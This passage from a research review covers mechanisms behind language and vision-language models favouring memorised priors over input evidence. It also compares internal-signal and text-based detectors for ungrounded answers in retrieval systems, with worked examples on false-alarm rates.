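- Removing the outputs of five consecutive early or middle MLPs at the subject's positions made the models favour the false statement much more when the subject was a picture. It had much less effect when the subject was a name.
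- Blocking attention from the name to the false statement moved the models strongly towards memory. Restoring the MLPs' original outputs largely cancelled this shift, so most of it passed through the MLPs. For pictures, both changes had little effect.
- Copying the picture's late activations back into the first layer, which gives the model a subject it has already recognised, reduced answers from memory to near the level for names.

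The last intervention gives early layers activations they never normally receive, so it could also weaken recall directly. Gemma 3 27B is a useful check. It had no consistent gap between names and pictures, and blocking attention to the statement made it rely more on memory for both. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still had a gap.

Another test also put the picture into the false statement ("The person pictured is ..."). The models relied on memory less when the question repeated the same picture. A different picture of the same person or building reduced that reliance less, and asking about the subject by name increased it. The false statement seems to suppress memory best when the subject appears in the same form in the statement and the question. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't close the gap.

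### Demonstrations that weaken the prior

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, use worked examples in the prompt to distinguish errors caused by the prior from errors caused by weak visual skills. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they show the model other animals with their correct leg counts. If the model then counts correctly, it could count the legs all along, and the earlier error probably came from the prior. If it still fails, it may lack the skill. Their five tasks cover counting, colours, shapes, the direction an object faces, and the relative positions of objects.

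Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradict the prior, but by only 2.9 points on images that agree with it. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version rose by 15.1 points on contradicting images and fell by 1.6 points on agreeing ones. Teaching the answer format alone should have raised accuracy on both kinds of image, although the models had less room to improve on images that agree with the prior.

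The demonstrations may also have taught the models to rely less on the familiar answer. Where possible, half of the demonstrations showed images that contradicted the prior, so a model could learn that strange animals were common in the test. Both models became 6–7 points worse at counting legs on ordinary animals, which would be consistent with relying less on the familiar count. Using demonstrations of ordinary animals alone would help separate this effect from a greater use of visual evidence.

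Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a masking experiment. They identified image positions whose activations resembled words linked to the prior, such as "peacock", and hid them from the model while it answered. Positions that resembled "leg" stayed visible unless they also resembled "peacock". Without any demonstrations, this raised accuracy on the counting task from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma 4 31B and by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B. On all five tasks, it worked better than hiding the same number of random positions.

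Removing the cue for the familiar answer comes close to the test needed for text conflicts, which is to weaken memory's contribution while leaving the evidence alone. Many of the corrected errors were probably cases where the prior had overridden the evidence, because the model could use the remaining evidence once the cue was gone. The demonstrations appear to have a related effect, since they shifted the models' attention from the positions linked to the prior to the relevant visual details.

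Demonstrations didn't reliably help when the visual task was hard. On plain images of 8 to 16 shapes, with no animal to bias the answer, they improved accuracy for some counts and reduced it for others. Counting errors can therefore come from the prior or from the difficulty of the visual task. In half of the failures Zhou and colleagues studied, probes never found the true count, and many of those may be errors that demonstrations wouldn't fix.

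### Words that drift from both the image and the text

In *ROT*, Du, Zhan and Yang (2026) found that LLaVA 1.5 7B's activations were less similar to those of the preceding text when it hallucinated objects than when it produced other words. One might expect the reverse if hallucinations came from relying too heavily on language. They had the model describe 3,000 images and compared its words for objects that weren't there with its other words. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the text positions, weighted by the model's attention to them, and did the same for the image positions. They then measured the cosine similarity between each average and the activation of the word being generated.

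Hallucinated words had lower similarity to both the text and the image. In one caption of a skateboarding scene, the model invented a clock. The word "clock" had a similarity of 0.36 to the text and 0.20 to the image, compared with 0.54 and 0.36 for a fence that was in the scene. Du and colleagues conclude that the activations for such words have drifted away from the whole context, and that too much reliance on language doesn't fully explain them.

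The finding counts against the idea that the model merely follows its own earlier words, but it is weaker evidence about priors stored in the weights. If MLPs retrieve "clock" because rooms often contain clocks, they add something to the residual stream that came from neither the image nor the text, and this could lower both similarities. Both similarities might therefore fall because a stored prior determined the word, or because the model lost information about the scene for some other reason. Hallucinated words may also be rarer than other words or come later in a caption, which could affect the similarities too.

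Du and colleagues tried to correct the drift by rotating the activation towards a mixture of the text and image averages whenever the similarities were low. In later layers, they also smoothed the changes from one layer to the next. Together, these steps reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 54.4% to 33.0%. Smoothing alone reduced it to 40.5%, so most of the reduction did not require correcting the drift. Rotating the activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction would show whether the context matters or whether any moderate disturbance makes the model mention fewer absent objects.

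## Using internal signals to check that answers rest on the input

An organisation that runs a document assistant would like to catch unsupported answers before anyone relies on them. Knowing why an answer is unsupported would also help it choose the right fix.

### What the cause adds to an alarm

*RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) sorts the failures of retrieval systems by the repair they need. The search may return too much irrelevant text or too little evidence, or the model may make too little use of the evidence it has. In the paper's tests, keyword search mostly led to repairs for irrelevant text. Searching by meaning left fewer failures, mainly cases where the model left evidence unused or the search found only some of the evidence for a question with several parts.

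An invented example shows how a wrong diagnosis can waste time and money and hide an error that the system had already caught. A shop's current policy gives customers 14 days to return a laptop, and the search puts that policy in the model's input. The model answers "30 days", a common period in its training data, and a detector flags the answer as unsupported. The system treats every alarm as a sign of missing evidence, so it searches again. The right document was already the top result, so the new results are less relevant, and they include last year's policy, which allowed 30 days. The model repeats its answer and cites the old policy, and a check that accepts any supporting passage now approves it.

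The opposite mistake is to make a model reread a passage that lacks the answer. This wastes a model call and can lead the model to invent an answer, just as an instruction to rely on visual evidence made mirages more common.

Much of the diagnosis needs no access to activations. After some initial checks, such as whether the system follows instructions, *RAGExplorer* (2026) tests whether the search results contain at least 70% of the sentences that a benchmark marks as evidence. The threshold is below 100% because systems can often answer correctly from part of the evidence. It then checks whether the system passed the evidence to the model. If so, it attributes the error to the model overlooking the evidence or reasoning badly from it. In ordinary use nobody has marked the evidence, so another model has to judge whether the passages are sufficient, as in Joren and colleagues' work. *Doctor-RAG*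 fine-tunes a model to make this judgement, name the type of error and locate the step where it occurred.

Both schemes group cases where the model's prior overrides the evidence with other failures to use the evidence, and separating them takes another run without the passages. An internal signal would be most useful if it could make this distinction during the original run. Even then, a system could manage without knowing the cause by always rereading the passages first and searching only if the answer is still unsupported. That order could have avoided the harm in the laptop case, and knowing the cause would then mainly save a step.

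### Scoring the passage and memory

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built an early detector from the components that seem to handle the two sources. For each word of a response, it computes two kinds of score:

1. The passage score, one per attention head, starts from the 10% of passage tokens to which the head attends most. It is the cosine similarity between the average of their last-layer activations and the last-layer activation of the current token.
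2. The memory score, one per MLP, compares the model's predictions for the next token just before and just after that MLP. The more the MLP changes the prediction, the higher the score.

The detector then combines the scores from selected heads and late MLPs, with weights α and β:

hallucination score = α × (sum of memory scores) − β × (sum of passage scores)

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher passage scores for sound responses than for hallucinated ones. Disturbing the selected heads or amplifying the selected MLPs made sound responses less probable, more so than the same changes to other components.

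The scores only roughly measure what their names suggest. A model that misreads the border passage and answers "Hungary" could get a high passage score, because it took the word from the passage. An MLP can change a prediction without recalling a fact. Sun and colleagues also found lower memory scores when the model knew the right answer than when it didn't know and hallucinated, which would be odd if the score simply measured how much stored knowledge the model used.

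In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that earlier work linked such scores to hallucinations without showing that the scores measure the model's use of the passage or of its memory. Their passage score compares the model's predictions given the retrieved documents with its predictions given random ones. Their memory score measures how late in the network the model settles on its next word.

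These scores were checked against four predictions. For example, the passage score should be higher when the model has documents, and the memory score should be higher when it has none. All four predictions held in all four models. But each test uses over 65,000 tokens, so averages can differ reliably even if the scores are weak evidence about a single answer. A model may also settle on a word late because the word is hard to choose, whatever its source.

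The table compares AUROCs from both papers on RAGTruth, a dataset of question answering, summarization and other tasks in which people marked hallucinations. "Entropy" is the average spread of the model's predictions, which can be computed without special knowledge of the model's components.

| Model | Sun: ReDeEP | Sun: best other detector | Sun: entropy | Yeh: LUMINA | Yeh: ReDeEP | Yeh: entropy |
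|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP's lead over the best alternative was small, and its large lead over entropy in the Llama 2 models shrank in the later test. Sun and colleagues report entropy results for the two Llama 2 models that are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On a second dataset, HalluRAG, Yeh and colleagues found that entropy beat ReDeEP in all three models tested (0.78–0.92 compared with 0.68–0.79), while LUMINA reached 0.92–0.99.

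Whether a high memory score indicates an error may depend on the task. *FACTUM* (2026) finds that in long answers with citations, MLPs contributed more when a citation was correct. It attributes false citations to poor coordination between attention and MLPs rather than to too much reliance on memory. A detector that treats a high memory score as a warning would then penalise correct citations.

ReDeEP and LUMINA also assume that the passage is relevant and correct, so they aren't designed to detect missing evidence. They predict a single label, hallucinated or not, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they can distinguish an override from a misreading.

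### A small model that checks a larger one

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues at Pegasi AI (2025) adapt ReDeEP's scores for questions about company financial reports. They compute the scores in Qwen3 0.6B, which has 448 attention heads and 28 MLPs, and train a classifier on the scores to flag hallucinated sentences. If it flags any sentence, the whole response counts as hallucinated.

They tested the detector on answers by Qwen3 0.6B itself and by GPT-4.1 mini. In the table, precision is the percentage of flagged responses that were hallucinated, and recall is the percentage of hallucinated responses that were flagged. RAGAS is a tool that uses a language model, here GPT-4.1, to check an answer against its documents.

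| Detector | Qwen answers: precision | Recall | F1 | GPT answers: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 63.9 | 89.8 | 74.7 | 62.9 | 94.0 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 77.3 | 93.0 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 66.3 | 76.9 |
| RAGAS | 68.5 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, asked directly | 70.3 | 20.3 | 31.5 | 78.8 | 31.3 | 44.8 |

The classifier did far better than the small model did when asked directly, but the classifier also had labelled training examples. It came close to GPT-5 on answers by GPT-4.1 mini. An F1 of 75 is only 8 points above the 67 that flagging every response would score if half were hallucinated. Computing the scores is also slow, taking 42 seconds per example on average.

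When Qwen reads GPT-4.1 mini's answers, its activations can't show where GPT-4.1 mini got them, so the classifier can only measure how well the answers fit the documents, as a text checker does. Yeh and colleagues also found that LUMINA often worked when one model scored another's responses. Using one model to score another is useful for checking closed models, but a "memory score" computed this way doesn't identify the cause of an error.

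### False alarms when errors are rare

Tan and colleagues argue that high recall matters more than precision, since a later check can remove false alarms. The workload for that check depends on how common ungrounded answers are. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are ungrounded, and its detector catches 90% of the ungrounded answers but also flags 5% of the grounded ones. The later check would have to review 670 flagged answers, 490 of which are grounded.

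| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Grounded | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alerts (about 27%) are right. If half of the answers were ungrounded, the same detector would be right in 95% of its alerts. AUROC is the same in both cases, so a good AUROC on a balanced test is a poor guide to how many false alarms people will see. A 2% rate of ungrounded answers is plausible, since the share of claims that stayed the same when passages were edited in *Cited but Unused* was as low as 1.2% for one model.

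The percentages for InterpDetect on GPT-4.1 mini are consistent with it flagging 78 of 83 hallucinated responses and raising 46 false alarms. If the test also included 83 grounded responses, the false-alarm rate was about 55%. At that rate, if 2% of answers were ungrounded, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct.

A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the 670 alerts in the example go to a second detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate, whose errors are independent of the first one's. It would keep 162 of the correct alerts and about 25 of the false ones, so 87% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But if both detectors respond to unusual wording, they would raise many of the same false alarms, so the second would add little.

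### Evidence that disappears while the answer stays the same

A second check is to remove the evidence and ask again, but the model may give the same answer without it. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) studies this problem in systems that shorten long inputs to save computation. In its example, a US travel guide says to drive on the right, and shortening the guide deletes that sentence. One model still answers "right" by default, so comparing its answers before and after the deletion reveals no problem. The system then passes the shortened guide to another model, which answers "left" by default.

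When researchers gave models a version of the context that no longer contained the answer, 18–22% of the originally correct answers stayed the same. The researchers call this *silent evidence loss*, and it is common even on questions that draw on several paragraphs.

Their detector, SELD, looks at the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of the answer. It compares the scores for the original text with those for the shortened text:

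SELD = 1 − correlation between the two sets of scores

Suppose the only possible answers are "right", "both" and "left", and their scores change from 10, 4 and 2 to 10, 2 and 4. The probability of "right" is 99.7% both times, so comparing the probabilities shows almost no change. But the correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.88, which gives a SELD of 0.12. The detector is responding to the swap between "both" and "left", two answers the model almost never gives.

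A detector could succeed just by noticing that text is missing. To prevent this, Lei and Liu compared two versions of the same paragraph, one missing a sentence with evidence and the other missing a sentence of the same length without evidence. The first column of results covers pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer, and gives the percentage where the detector scored the deletion of evidence higher. The second column comes from a separate test and gives the AUROC for detecting that shortening the input had made a previously good answer entirely wrong.

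| Check | Evidence lost, answer unchanged | Answer lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is the same | 50.0 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Drop in the original answer's probability | 53.9 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Change in the predicted probabilities | 70.3 | 0.81–0.83 |
| SELD | 82.7 | 0.72–0.79 |

The two kinds of loss need different checks, and combining SELD with a comparison of answers worked better than either alone. On text from a real compression program, SELD picked the loss of evidence in 83.2% of pairs, compared with 74.4% for the change in probabilities.

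The signal doesn't depend on the most probable words, since leaving out the top 1,000 tokens hardly changed the result. It also didn't require activations. Comparing the model's final activations gave 82.5%, so the output scores contained as much of this signal as the last layer did.

Stored knowledge explains few of the unchanged answers. In 751 of the pairs, the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a name needed to reach it, but the models could answer correctly without any context in only 87 of these. The other unchanged answers may have relied on clues in the remaining text, or they may have been wrong both before and after the deletion.

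SELD needs the original text for comparison, and its scores aren't directly comparable between questions. The sentences marked as evidence support the answer but may not be necessary for it. A high score shows that shortening the text changed the model's preferences, but not that the original answer rested on the deleted sentence. Lei and Liu warn against using SELD in place of a proper review when the stakes are high.

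### When a probe knows more than the output

An overseer doesn't need a probe if the output scores already contain the signal. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how often they do. They gave models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the others differed from a correct conclusion by one change in meaning.

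When asked whether conclusions were valid, Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from its training data. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also distinguished them, with an AUROC of 0.887, so this knowledge was at least partly visible in the model's output scores. The model favored "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions, but it still scored "yes" above "no" for invalid ones. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

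In larger models the probe added less:

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the "yes" minus "no" score | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped largely because 113 answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". Probes still had some value. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe correctly judged 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged.

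A probe meant to detect whether a conclusion follows from its premises should fail without them. In one test, removing the premises lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.962 to 0.817, and substituting premises from another problem lowered it to 0.828. Many of the false conclusions evidently looked implausible on their own. When the false conclusion instead swapped two roles in the true one, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, which is much better evidence that the probe was detecting a judgement based on the input.

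All of the models had at most 8 billion parameters and the problems were artificial, so the gap between probes and output could be larger for other models and problems. Still, comparing the two takes little extra work for anyone who already has access to the activations.

### Conditions for trusting a grounding monitor

A monitor that uses internal signals should beat a classifier that uses only the text. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write conclusions rather than judge them. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the answer, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probes did (0.947 compared with 0.818 under strict marking). The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text alone.

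A check based on internal signals should also work on new domains without new labels. ReDeEP's results on HalluRAG show why this matters, and InterpDetect has results only for financial reports. The check's threshold must still fit the new domain, even if its AUROC there is good. A poorly fitting threshold was the main problem when the unanswerability direction from one dataset was applied to another.

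The labels need to cover more than conflicts between passage and memory, because a monitor that passes a conflict test may only be detecting surprising passages. *RAGognizer* (2026) avoids conflicts by using only recent facts that the model can't have learned, along with questions that its passages don't answer, so correct recall can't be mistaken for use of the passage. But the data exclude cases in which a true memory and the passage agree, and most cases in which one overrides the other, so a full test would also need conflict data. AttriWiki's probe had a similar gap for facts that were both in the passage and known to the model.

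Labels for truth can't replace labels for grounding. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three models the same questions with no passage, a correct passage and a misleading one. Misleading passages often turned correct answers into wrong ones that the models gave with high confidence. Those answers are false but grounded, because they follow the input. A monitor trained on truth should flag them, while a grounding monitor should accept them and leave the error for a check on the source. Probes usually beat measures of uncertainty in the paper's tests, but those tests seem to have included no passages, so they don't show how the probes handle misleading ones.

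Researchers should compare the monitor's results with those from removing the passage and asking the question again. If the two methods almost always agree, the monitor may save computation but adds little new information. Disagreements need a closer look because either method can be wrong about whether the model used the passage.

### Whether cheaper checks are enough

There is a good case for checking answers without using activations. Outside assessors often lack access to them, and *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring internal states mainly to teams that run their own models. Using text alone, GPT-5 and RAGAS had higher F1 scores than InterpDetect on both sets of answers. An instruction to abstain also worked better than the probe gate on single questions in all four models tested. Half of the LUMINA detector is itself a behavioural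 test, because its passage score comes from swapping the documents and reading the output probabilities.

The main reply is that behavioural checks have blind spots and drawbacks too. Comparing answers can't detect silent evidence loss. Asking a model whether the passages were sufficient did worse than SELD in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, by 8–18 percentage points, and tied in the other two. This supports examining more than the answer, but output scores were enough, and a company could share those with an assessor without releasing its model's weights.

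A better argument for using activations is that checking them takes less computation. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, point to the high cost of having another language model judge every answer, and look for internal features that could replace the judge. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) uses string matching, text similarity and a language model to label training examples, then runs a probe on activations alone. Such a probe adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway, and it could flag a problem before the answer is finished. But it also learns any systematic mistakes in its labels.

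This suggests using a probe as a first filter and running the more demanding checks only on the answers it flags. In the earlier example, that would mean rerunning 670 answers instead of 10,000. The filter would still miss 20 ungrounded answers, so an organisation would need to check a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many ungrounded ones get through.

### Training models to remember less

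Another approach weakens the prior instead of monitoring it. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replace names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as "PERSON184" before training a model from scratch. The model can learn how sentences about people work without learning facts about particular people. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and passages in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

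The table compares ordinary and "knowledgeless" versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, both trained on 10 billion tokens. The passages for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and FEVER (a fact-checking test) came from a keyword search. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD without the passage | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| SQuAD with the passage | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 |
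| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Abstained on Natural Questions | 11 | 19 |

Recall nearly disappeared, while the use of passages improved. The reported relative gains of 20–25% with retrieved passages roughly fit the results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but the gain on FEVER was only about 6%. When the models could call a search tool, unsupported answers to Natural Questions fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

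The models are small, and the researchers fine-tuned them on each benchmark, so the results may not carry over to a leading general-purpose model. Hiding the names during use could by itself prevent much recall, but it also removes knowledge that a reader legitimately needs. For example, a model that sees only a placeholder for Paris can't infer that Ali lives in France. The software can also give "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, which makes it harder to tell that a passage is about one person.

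Cohen and colleagues' models can recall almost no facts about named people and places, so they could help test detectors that measure reliance on remembered facts. A detector's score should be much lower for these models than for the ordinary versions. If it is just as high, the detector is probably measuring something else.
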